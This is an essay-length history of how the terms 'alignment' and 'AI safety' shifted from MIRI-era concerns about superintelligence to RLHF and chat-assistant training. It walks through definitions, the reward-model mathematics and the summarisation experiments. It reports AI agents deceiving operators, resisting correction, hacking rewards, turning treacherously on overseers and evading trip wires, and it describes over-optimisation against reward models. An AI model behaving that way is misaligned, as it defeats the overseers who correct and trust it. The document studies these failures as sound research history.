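# How alignment ideas changed meaning as mainstream machine learning adopted them

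## What "alignment" and "AI safety" meant before machine learning adopted them, 2014–2018

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend for them. The name came into public use in 2014 among a small group of computer scientists and philosophers who expected machines to surpass human abilities and doubted that people could correct them afterwards. Researchers with the same worry also had hopes for interpretability, the study of the computation inside an AI system, and for debate, a 2018 proposal to train two systems to argue against each other before a less capable judge.

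All three ideas are now part of ordinary machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds systems by training them on data. Their purpose often changed as the field adopted them. An engineer aligning a customer-service chatbot in 2026 may only want it to be polite and follow instructions.

### A problem, a method and a name

An alignment idea has a problem, a method and a name. The problem is the danger that the researchers who proposed the idea wanted to remove, and their statement of it at the time is the idea's original rationale. The method is the procedure they proposed. Others can adopt any one of these without the other two. A company can use a method that safety researchers devised to make its product more agreeable, without ever considering machines more powerful than people. A laboratory can work on the original problem with new tools and under a different name.

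"Meaning change" is a neutral term for any shift in how an idea is understood. "Dilution" is the narrower case in which someone adopts an idea's name or method but drops the problem it was meant to address. Because memories of what a word used to mean are unreliable, identifying dilution requires dates and exact wording.

### Language models and the fear of stronger systems

Today's chatbots run on language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. It takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Pretraining sets the parameters. A program feeds the network an enormous body of text and keeps nudging the parameters so that the tokens that really came next receive higher probability. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, training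 pushes down the quantity

−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is small when the network gave high probability to what followed.

A pretrained model continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or may produce more questions, because its training text includes both answered questions and lists of questions. Fine-tuning trains the same network further on a smaller, more selective set of material, such as sample answers. Preference fine-tuning uses judgements about which of two answers is better, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

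The early definitions of alignment were written with agents in mind. An agent is a system that acts in the world to score well on an objective function, a formula that assigns a number to outcomes. In reinforcement learning the score is a reward, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned more of it.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* that such an agent might be dangerous if it were much more capable than people. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so by default the agent would have reason to take resources that people are using. That would put it at odds with its operators and give it an incentive to deceive them and resist repair. The argument doesn't depend on malice, and Soares and Fallenstein saw no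 reason to expect a machine to have a lust for power, a sense of fairness or compassion.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a second MIRI agenda, explained why better systems might be harder to supervise. Its example is a program that learns to play a video game by being rewarded for its score. If the program finds a glitch that yields huge scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the game. A more capable learner finds more glitches, so improving the system can make it less likely to do what the programmers intended. If the system can also represent facts about its programmers, it has a reason to hide a faulty objective from them, because they will want to fix the fault once they notice it, and the system will then achieve less of its current objective.

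Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave a more general version in November 2014. A system that optimises a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often push the remaining n − k to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the outcome may be terrible. This happens because improving the variables in the objective can mean making the others worse. For example, a robot scored only on speed will break any amount of china to save one more second.

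All of this assumes a system that has a fixed objective, plans far ahead in the real world and knows about the people in charge. No system in 2014 had all three traits. When researchers first defined these terms, they did not have to consider whether a network trained to predict text ever would.

### Six definitions in four years

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom used "the control problem" to mean the problem of controlling what a superintelligence would do. He treated it as a principal–agent problem of the kind economists study, with the project that builds the machine as principal and the machine as agent. The project could try to give the machine suitable motives. It could also limit what the machine was able to do, for instance by sealing it off from the outside world, known in the field as boxing.

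Russell's "value alignment" concerned a machine's goals. In his November 2014 comment, which Taylor and colleagues quote, he warned that a system's objective "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". In a later essay for the website Edge, he distinguished being better at making decisions from making better decisions. A machine whose only goal is to make paper clips may invent astonishing technology to do so and still make dumb decisions. He suggested that machines might learn a reward function by watching people act, a technique known as inverse reinforcement learning. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning would learn how much the owner values coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

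Russell gave two reasons for the research in that essay. One was that machines more capable than humans might cause "species-ending problems". The other, which he called much more immediate, was that domestic robots and self-driving cars would need to share a good deal of the human value system. In undated lecture slides, he wrote that value alignment was needed "even for subintelligent systems in human environments". He also expected industry to have solid economic incentives to solve the problem. One respected version of alignment therefore applied to ordinary products and had a commercial motive from the beginning.

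MIRI released its research agenda on 23 December 2014 (*Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). In it, Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". They broke the task into building an agent that would pursue the goals it was given, specifying beneficial goals, and making sure that the agent would cooperate while its programmers corrected their inevitable mistakes. They required confidence in a system to rest on a theory of why it was safe, not just on its seeming to meet these requirements. They chose topics partly because "normal" AI research would not otherwise study them, so mainstream adoption was hardly the plan.

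By 2016, deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was producing results that MIRI could not ignore. On 27 July 2016, MIRI announced another research agenda and said it would spend about half of its research time on it (*New paper*, 2016). The agenda, by Taylor and colleagues, asked how to ensure that the behaviour of learning systems is "aligned with the interests of the operators". This short formula dropped the word "beneficial" and referred to the operators instead of humanity. The agenda still considered people beyond the operators, since it also asked that systems act "without posing risks to society at large". Its opening example is a system asked to plan a search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. A plan to rent computers for an efficient search would be welcome, but not one to fill the world with robotic laboratories that damage the biosphere, even though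 it might find the cure.

A MIRI staff member later attributed the shift to the institute's conclusion that working out humanity's considered values in full was too ambitious for a first powerful system. In practice, the staff member recalled, "aligned" came to mean something closer to "aimable". The test problem became the deliberately unphilosophical one of getting an AI to produce two strawberries identical down to the cell, with nothing strange or disruptive happening along the way. The staff member advised treating this account with caution, because Nate Soares, co-author of the 2014 agenda, had skimmed it and found that it did not quite match his own memory.

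Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, gave the broadest definition on Arbital, an online reference site. *AI alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2015) used the phrase for the whole topic of developing advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". The page lists a creation date of 26 March 2015 and an update on 27 January 2017. A screenshot from January 2017 has the broad wording, but nobody in the later arguments over the term could produce the 2015 text, so the earlier date is likely but not certain. Yudkowsky disliked "control problem" because it suggested wrestling with a rocket that already pointed the wrong way. He also objected to "AI safety". Though he was the person most closely identified with the fear of superintelligence, he argued for making alignment normal engineering. Engineers have no separate theory of bridge safety, he wrote, because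 making a bridge stay up is part of building it, and steering an AI should likewise be part of building it.

Paul Christiano, who had been writing a blog about "AI control", published the narrowest definition on 7 April 2018. He called an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition, known as intent alignment, describes only the system's motive. An assistant who buys apples because it thinks H likes them is aligned with H, even if H prefers oranges. An aligned system can still misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, hold mistaken moral views or build an unaligned successor while trying to build an aligned one.

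Christiano called his own definition extremely imprecise. Nobody knew how to tell what a machine was "trying" to do, and he thought it was a mistake to infer its aims from the objective used in training. Evolution, for example, optimised humans for reproduction, but humans do not set out to maximise it.

The discussion that followed focused on what the narrow definition left out. One supporter liked that it cleanly separated motive from competence, because a system that tries to help will still make mistakes but is much less likely to cause human extinction. A critic replied that the definition excluded some urgent problems. A well-meaning system could give people power faster than their judgement matured, or offer them persuasive but wrong moral arguments, and so damage the values it was trying to serve. The critic argued that classifying such failures as problems of competence suggested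 they mattered less. Christiano partly agreed and withdrew his remark that the excluded problems were less urgent, but he kept the definition because he wanted to be able to discuss the problem of motive separately.

These definitions lead to different conclusions in particular cases. If a government orders its AI system to plan the persecution of a minority and the system tries its best to comply, the system is aligned with that government under Christiano's definition. MIRI's 2016 phrase about the operators' interests suggests the same conclusion. Under the December 2014 definition, the system is not aligned because its goal is not beneficial, and under Yudkowsky's, the project has failed. If a laboratory keeps a hostile system in a sealed computer and gets useful, harmless work from it, Bostrom would consider the control problem solved for the time being. Yudkowsky's definition allows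 sealing the computer to count as alignment work. Christiano explicitly excluded such containment because he defined alignment as avoiding the conflict of preferences altogether.

### Who coined the term

Accounts conflict over who chose the word "alignment". Yudkowsky credited Russell with the phrase "value alignment problem". A MIRI staff member recalled that Russell had suggested "the alignment problem" in conversation in 2014, when he and MIRI both wanted to replace "Friendly AI", the name MIRI had used since 2001, and neither liked Bostrom's "control problem". MIRI then preferred "AI alignment" to "value alignment" because it did not want readers to think that learning human values was the whole task. In another account, MIRI took the word from Russell's published comment of November 2014. However, someone who hosted Russell at an event later wrote that they had asked him and he said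 he had not coined the name.

MIRI's draft agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and used "aligned AI" by 20 November, although earlier drafts already contained the phrase "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers". Those dates are consistent with MIRI adopting "aligned" after a conversation with Russell or after reading his comment. Shapiro and Shachter had already used "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper, which few people cited and which Russell may or may not have known. His denial could be accurate if he thought the question was about who used the words first. The documents establish that Russell and MIRI both began using the word in public in the last weeks of 2014, but who said it first can only be answered from people's memories.

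According to the MIRI recollection, Russell and MIRI had understood "Friendly AI" differently, and they noticed only after both had switched to "alignment". Russell meant giving the machine good goals that defer to humans, while MIRI meant getting good results from powerful AI by whatever technical means worked, including containment. If the recollection is right, "alignment" was ambiguous before anyone outside this circle had adopted it.

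### How "AI safety" widened

The meaning of "AI safety" changed in the same years. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, David Krueger says the phrase came in around 2015, in what he views as an effort to legitimise existential safety (work on preventing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) by broadening the subject to include things like "making self-driving cars not crash". Krueger is a machine learning researcher and a founding research director of AISI, the British government's AI institute, and he belonged to the community he describes. His *Diary of a Doomer* recounts how AI researchers went from not knowing about extinction arguments to active hostility, and how AI safety then became "(perhaps begrudgingly) respected as a legitimate research topic".

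His example of the broadening is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a June 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design of real-world ...". They noted that public discussion had focused on superintelligent agents with badly specified goals. They thought that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation.

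"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route (a negative side effect). If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision (reward hacking). It should treat a stray candy wrapper differently from a stray phone, but its owners don't have time to check every such decision and need other ways to supervise it (scalable oversight). It should experiment with mopping strategies without putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet (safe exploration). It should also notice when habits learned in one building are dangerous in another (distributional shift).

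Much of Krueger's account is consistent with this text. The paper defines an accident broadly enough to include a robot breaking a vase, and it deliberately moves the discussion away from superintelligence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later used that breadth, matching three of the problems with a real-world case each to look for difficulties the framework had missed.

Other parts of Krueger's account need qualifying. The paper did not introduce the phrase "AI safety", since Amodei and colleagues note that public discussions already often used it for reducing accident risk. The paper's stated reasons are precision and a wish for problems that were ready for experiment, not legitimacy. Krueger's account of the motive is his own judgement, though an informed one, since the acknowledgements thank him for detailed feedback on the paper.

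Amodei and colleagues also described their topics as useful against risks "both short- and long-term" and expected them to matter more as systems gained autonomy. Their section on reward hacking expressed the worry about superintelligence in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. They considered an agent whose reward passes through a human, which gives it an incentive to coerce or harm that person. They suggested planting trip wires, deliberate weaknesses that reveal an agent's attempt to cheat, but conceded that a sufficiently capable agent might see through the trip wire and do its damage less obviously.

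In the second MIRI agenda, published the following month, Taylor and colleagues found a fair amount of overlap with the work of Amodei and colleagues. They used the term inductive ambiguity identification for what Amodei and colleagues called robustness to distributional shift, and wrote that "the underlying technical challenge is the same". But they set a much higher standard for a solution, so an engineer could publish work that met Amodei and colleagues' standard and still fell far short of theirs. Amodei and colleagues asked for a model that often performs well on unfamiliar data and knows when it is performing badly. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees that after some period a system "makes zero significant mistakes", and they regarded any solution as unsatisfactory in the long run if it depended on the system's failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy.

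Both traditions cited the same old experiment but drew different lessons from it. Bird and Layzell had used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that would oscillate, and the algorithm produced a crude radio that picked up the signal of a nearby computer. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that tests alone would never be enough for a system smarter than its designers, and that theory had to come first. Amodei and colleagues listed the result as an example of reward hacking and proposed experiments to provoke the problem deliberately.

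"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" kept the name "AI safety", but its methods were recognisably those of machine learning, and it widened the problem from catastrophe to accidents of every size. The paper still treated catastrophe as one end of a range, so it did not itself dilute the idea, but it made it possible for others to work only on the smaller accidents. MIRI did not object at the time. Taylor and colleagues called the other agenda valuable and also used "AI safety" for a field with both "strictly near-term and strictly long-term issues".

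The broader meaning of "AI safety" persisted into the 2020s. When Krueger joined AISI, his fellow research director, Yarin Gal, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher. Krueger considers the broadening a partial success. He also says that people later promoted the term "existential safety" to fight the dilution that had "seemed strategically useful a few years prior".

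### Was there one original meaning?

Krueger believes "alignment" was originally more sharply defined than "safety". In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* he writes that people invented the term for "the hard technical problem of AI existential safety", which is how to make a system so aligned with your interests that you can delegate to it and trust it not to act against you. If he is right, every later use of the term for chatbots departs from its original meaning.

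Christiano has argued that "there was no time when alignment meant" that AI does not kill everyone. He reviewed the early uses and argued that Russell's value alignment, MIRI's beneficial goals, Bostrom's control problem and his own intent alignment were all broader than avoiding extinction. He was most critical of Yudkowsky's definition, which he called terrible. Under it, work on fairness and even plain improvements in capability would count as alignment, because nearly everyone in AI thinks their work helps to produce good outcomes. He argued that people who define a word as whatever really matters cannot complain of drift when others disagree about what matters. In his view, a community had defined its own terms badly and smuggled contested empirical claims into them, rather than losing a clear term to outsiders.

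Christiano's critic conceded that alignment had perhaps never referred exclusively to existential risk, but said that talk of "AI alignment" on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this discussion took place, had usually been primarily about that risk. Bostrom's formal definition might mention only harm to a project's interests, the critic argued, but the surrounding chapter was plainly about catastrophe and had nothing to do with, say, gender bias. The critic ended with a narrower claim, that some of what OpenAI called alignment was capability work, such as getting its language model, GPT, to understand instructions better. Christiano agreed that teaching a model to understand instructions was capability work, but he counted training it to follow instructions it already understood as alignment.

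The written definitions support Christiano, since none of the six confines alignment to preventing extinction, but the context in which the terms were used supports his critic. Soares and Fallenstein wrote of "catastrophic damage" from unaligned systems, and Bostrom's control problem applied to superintelligence by definition. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, because Christiano was defending his own definition and the critic was objecting to what the laboratories had done with the word. The evidence for the forum's usage is the weakest, because it rests on a participant's impression, which the participant admitted was "not backed by anything rigorous". Russell fits the critic's account least well, because he took extinction seriously but also wanted alignment for household robots.

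Nearly all of these writers were concerned with systems that might become more capable than the people in charge of them. Russell, who also had hopes for robots and cars, expressed the same concern when he commented that better decision-making may magnify small errors in a machine's values. This shared concern is a fairer measure of later adoption than any single wording or than extinction, which was never the definition. Work on a chatbot addresses the concern only if it bears on supervising stronger systems, whether or not it mentions catastrophe.

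Soares and Fallenstein had asked for a theory that would justify confidence in a machine smarter than any human. By the end of 2018, alignment could also mean an improvement over existing systems. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, published in November 2018, aimed for a "minimal viable product" that would suffice in practice. It assumed that learning what others intend is easy enough for most humans and so might be within reach of machine learning. It considered complete trust impossible and unnecessary, because developers needed only enough trust to say confidently that "our new systems are more aligned than the current systems".

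## Learning from human preferences as a first step, 2017–2020

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* aimed for a "minimal viable product" that depended on a method researchers at two AI laboratories, OpenAI and DeepMind, had tried the year before. They had taught a simulated robot to do backflips by watching pairs of short video clips and choosing the better one each time.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) started from the difficulty of writing down what people want. For example, nobody knows how to write a formula that scores how well a robot has scrambled an egg from its sensor readings. But people can recognise a good result even when they can't define it or produce it themselves. RLHF uses these judgements to train a second network, the reward model, whose scores are used in place of a formula.

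### How RLHF works

First, the system produces two outputs, such as two summaries of the same article, and a person picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they found that people compared video clips much more consistently than they scored them.

Next, developers fit the reward model r, which gives each output a number. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 converts two such numbers into the probability that a person will prefer output A to output B:

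P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)].

Only the difference between the scores matters, as with chess ratings, where the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one will win. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce

loss = −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output),

averaged over all the comparisons people have made.

If the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.2 and summary B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the predicted probability that a person will choose A is 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.69. If the person chooses A, the loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the person chooses B, the loss is −log 0.31, about 1.17, and training lowers A's score and raises B's, with a correction more than twice as strong. Because people make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance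 that any answer was random.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, and for a language model it is the model itself. A standard algorithm changes the policy so that its outputs earn higher scores from the reward model. The 2017 method had nothing to hold the policy near its starting point. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, added a penalty for this purpose when they applied reward learning to language models, following earlier work by Natasha Jaques and her colleagues. For an input x and an output y, the policy π receives

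R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)].

Here ρ is the language model before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from it. The logarithm's average over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on. It also discourages the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

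If training has made summary A twenty times as likely as it was under the starting model, the logarithm of that ratio is about 3. At β = 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news articles, the penalty is 0.3, and A's reward falls from 1.2 to 0.9.

The penalised problem has an exact solution, a policy that gives each output a probability proportional to ρ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). If the starting model wrote A and B equally often, this policy would write A about 2.2 times as often as B at β = 1, and almost 3,000 times as often at β = 0.1. Real training runs don't fully reach this policy, but a weak penalty can still turn a small error in the reward model into a large one in the trained policy.

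### Robots and video games

Christiano and colleagues first tested whether comparisons could replace a known score. For eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, they hid the score from the agent and hired contractors to compare clips one or two seconds long. The contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and typically spent three to five seconds on each comparison.

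With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched conventional reinforcement learning on the robot tasks, although training was less stable. The games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent failed to get past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human feedback did better than a standard algorithm that had access to the true score. That algorithm rarely passed another car by chance, whereas people gave credit for any progress towards passing one.

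The researchers then tried behaviours that had no existing score, and supplied the feedback themselves. Training an agent to do backflips took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time. With 1,300 comparisons, an agent in Enduro learned to drive level with the other cars instead of overtaking them, though changes in the background confused it.

The evidence is thin in places. Each result for human feedback on the robots and games comes from a single training run, and an author gave the feedback instead of contractors on two of the eight robot tasks. But the experiments did show that human feedback need not be expensive, which had been in doubt. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience. Christiano and colleagues estimated that for an Atari game, the labour cost about $36 at the American minimum wage and the computing about $25.

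They also found that people had to keep providing comparisons throughout training. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and maximising that part sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. Some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they repeated the same rally endlessly.

### Summaries that copied, and a flipped sign

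Ziegler and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They showed hired labellers four outputs at a time and asked them to pick the best. In the easier tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a happy or vividly descriptive style. After the model was trained on 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred its text to the original model's in 88 per cent of cases for happiness and 86 per cent for description.

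After the summarisation model was trained on 60,000 human judgements, labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. The researchers were rightly worried by this result, because the model had become a "smart copier" that lifted whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news. The labellers preferred the output of a trivial program that copied the source's first three sentences to the model's summaries.

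Copying helped accuracy, because a sentence lifted from an article is usually still true. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, they judged 26 of the copying model's to be accurate, against 8 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. But accuracy does not explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Labellers probably used copying as a shortcut because it is quick to check for, and the researchers failed to notice. The reward model had learned the labellers' judgements well enough, but those judgements differed from what the researchers wanted.

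A bug in the same project produced something much worse. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, so the language model pursued the lowest scores it could get. This would normally lead to incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model still had to write natural English. The labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was. The reward model had learned what people disliked as well as what they liked, so one coding error was enough to make the system pursue what they disliked. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to halt training, like the cord that stops a Toyota production line.

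In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues set out to fix problems with human labelling. Their team, which Christiano led at OpenAI, collected comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. Labellers came to agree with researchers on 77 per cent of comparisons between two summaries, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. In the 2019 project, researchers and labellers had picked the same best output out of four less than half the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

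The team used larger models of the same type as GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, and almost 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated human-written summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Some of the gain came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries. With length held equal, people still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65 per cent of the time. That model also summarised news articles nearly as well as a model trained on news.

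This reward model could detect small differences in meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a human-written summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97 per cent of the time. It was also biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the shorter version 76 per cent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63 per cent of the time.

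### What happens when training pushes too hard

A policy trained hard to raise its score will exploit errors like that one. To measure the effect, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying β to control how far each policy could move from its starting point. They asked people to compare each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

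A little optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With more, people's ratings fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually higher predicted scores went with worse summaries, an effect called over-optimisation. The reward model had learned from a limited number of comparisons between fairly ordinary summaries and had no reliable basis for scoring very unusual ones. A policy that searches for high scores tends to find the outputs that the reward model overrates. Taylor and colleagues had described the same danger in 2016, using the example of a game-playing program that exploits a glitch for points.

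The problem was worse with hand-written measures. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure, scores a summary by the words and phrases it shares with a reference summary. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised for ROUGE, summary quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they optimised for their learned reward models.

People could see the decline in these experiments because a bad summary of a Reddit post is easy to recognise. A developer who sees the decline can stop training earlier or raise β. If the output had been too difficult for people to judge, the developer would have had only the reward model's rising scores to go by.

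### Why safety researchers built it

Christiano had expected simple versions of this approach to run into trouble, and thought they might prove totally unworkable. In January 2023, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he described views he said he had held since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align a system was for people to evaluate its actions by their expected consequences and to train it towards the actions they rated highly. But evaluating consequences is hard, and he also worried about a "treacherous turn", in which a system that has behaved well turns on its overseers too quickly for them to correct it.

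Christiano was already interested in remedies, including iterated amplification. Before 2017, however, most machine learning researchers he spoke to, and many alignment researchers, thought human judgements were too expensive to train on. They expected the method to fail for that reason, so they had little interest in its deeper problems. Every remedy also required a system to learn from expensive judgements, so nobody could build one until the basic method worked. Christiano wrote that he took up RLHF "to try to facilitate and motivate work on fixes".

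This is a retrospective account, and he was defending himself against people who thought the work had done harm. The earlier papers mostly support him. Christiano and colleagues linked their 2017 experiments to the concerns that Bostrom, Russell and Amodei had raised about badly specified objectives. Ziegler and colleagues called theirs "a step in the direction of scalable reward learning", by which they meant methods such as amplification, recursive reward modelling and safety debate.

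The same papers also gave reasons to use RLHF that had nothing to do with superhuman machines. Ziegler and colleagues considered it important for capability as well as safety, and expected it to help with dialogue, where it is difficult to define success without asking the human participant. Stiennon and colleagues used the word "misalignment" for a defect in an ordinary product, the gap between imitating human-written text and producing text that people judge to be good. They warned that as systems grew more powerful, their mistakes would probably become "more subtle and safety-critical", but an engineer who wanted better summaries could use the method without considering that warning.

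### When people cannot judge the output

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) dealt with tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system. One person may be unable to take in all the information needed to compare two designs, and waiting years to see how each turns out would make learning very slow. If developers used passenger satisfaction instead, a capable system might learn to manipulate passengers into giving high ratings.

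In iterated amplification, a human H answers questions and can consult several copies of the current AI system X. To decide which of two transit designs is better, H might ask the copies separately about passenger numbers, building costs and the effect of closing a tunnel, then combine their answers. X learns to predict the answers of this team, which is written Amplify^H(X).

At first X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone, and X learns to copy H's answers to easy questions. Once X can handle those, H can use it to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns from these too. H working with X always stays a little ahead of X alone. If the process works, X eventually approximates the answers of an enormous team of people, although it may reach them by a different route. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) later defined the imitative form of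 amplification as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who has access to that model. It also considered having the human and model together inspect the model at intervals during training as a check.

RLHF needs a person who can tell which of two finished answers is better. Amplification can work without one if someone can divide the question into useful parts and combine the partial answers, so it helps with real problems only if they can be divided this way.

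The experiments in the 2018 paper left that undecided. Christiano and colleagues chose five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and wrote an algorithm to divide up the questions in place of a human. X learned almost as quickly as a system trained directly on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. This was evidence that the training process could be stable and efficient, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that it did not show whether people can decompose interesting tasks in the real world.

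The following month, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed recursive reward modelling, which keeps the person as a judge of finished work. Developers first use ordinary reward modelling to train an agent, A₁, on a task people can evaluate, perhaps estimating the cost of a stretch of track. With A₁'s help, a person then compares transit plans produced by a second agent, A₂, and developers use these judgements to train A₂'s reward model. A₂ can later help people evaluate A₃ on a harder task.

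The proposal assumes that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The paper acknowledges exceptions, such as a yes-or-no question, where checking the answer may take as much work as finding it. It argues that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to devise. The paper does not promise that the recursion will succeed, but it holds that any solution that fails to scale with the agents "can only serve as a stopgap", and by that standard RLHF with unaided human judges was a stopgap.

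Stiennon and colleagues came to a similar conclusion at the end of their 2020 paper. They were particularly interested in tasks where people cannot easily evaluate the output, and suggested training AI systems to help. Little of this existed yet. Christiano had hoped for a first amplification prototype using language models around the end of 2018, a schedule he later called about two and a half times too optimistic. His team had begun to study simple settings where people needed AI help with parts of a task.

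The models of the time may have been too weak for anything more. In a comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one contributor recalled expecting debate and decomposition to start working with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and being wrong by about two orders of magnitude. By 2025–2026 developers routinely used language models to criticise and grade other models' work, which is part of the help these proposals called for. How to supervise systems that surpass their human judges was still an open research problem.

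The basic method could be used without waiting for any of this. Stiennon and colleagues expected it to work for any task in which people can compare samples, including dialogue and translation. Christiano thought the summarisation work had made it ready for production, and some of his team started applying it to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT. He left the company at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

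## "Alignment" becomes a stage in training chat models, 2021–2026

In December 2021, a few months before OpenAI published its InstructGPT paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) called an AI aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". Anyone using a chatbot could apply this definition. The paper came from Anthropic, a rival company that Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff had founded earlier that year.

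### Helpful, honest and harmless

A helpful assistant attempts the task concisely, asks for details it needs and redirects a user who has an ill-informed plan, such as building a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information, is right 80 per cent of the time when it claims 80 per cent confidence, and doesn't claim abilities it lacks. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory language and politely refuses to help build a bomb. Askell and colleagues chose these words because they are simple, memorable and seem to cover most of what people want from an aligned AI. They acknowledged that all three criteria are somewhat subjective and said that whoever deploys an AI must take responsibility for how they define alignment.

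They were still worried about future systems, which they thought might produce "truly devastating results" if they became more powerful and more widely used. Earlier researchers had good reason to study specialised systems or pure theory, because they had no capable general-purpose AI to experiment on. That reason no longer applied once language models were available. Askell and colleagues agreed that aligning extremely capable systems would probably be a different kind of problem, but thought the best preparation was to align existing ones first. If researchers kept failing even at that, there would be a persuasive case for spending more on alignment and deploying models more cautiously.

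An appendix gives a more abstract definition, in which two agents are aligned to the degree that they rank outcomes the same way. An agent that wants only to satisfy another agent's desires is maximally aligned with that agent, even if it acts on a mistaken belief about what those desires are. This is close to Christiano's intent alignment. Askell and colleagues argued that an assistant that is always helpful, honest and harmless towards a group of people is probably highly aligned with them in this sense too. The argument depends heavily on the assistant always behaving this way, but developers can only observe its behavior in the conversations they test, and early alignment researchers had worried about systems that behave well until they have a reason not to.

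The appendix also describes a fourth criterion that Askell and colleagues considered, that an assistant be "handleable". Such an assistant would always respond to human feedback and carry out instructions as people meant them. They compared this to corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction that MIRI had required of a smarter-than-human system in 2014. They reasoned that an assistant without this quality would already be less helpful and more harmful, so the criterion was not strictly necessary, though they thought it might deserve special attention. The definition that other developers adopted therefore left out the requirement closest to the original rationale.

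Askell and colleagues first tried to produce such an assistant with a prompt, which is text that a model receives before it answers. Their 4,600-word prompt contained 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. It improved the models' scores on tests of the three criteria, and larger models, of up to 52 billion parameters, improved more. None of the conversations included a refusal, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. But the researchers worried that a prompt might only produce an imitation of honesty. For example, a model playing the part of an assistant might falsely imply that it could book a flight.

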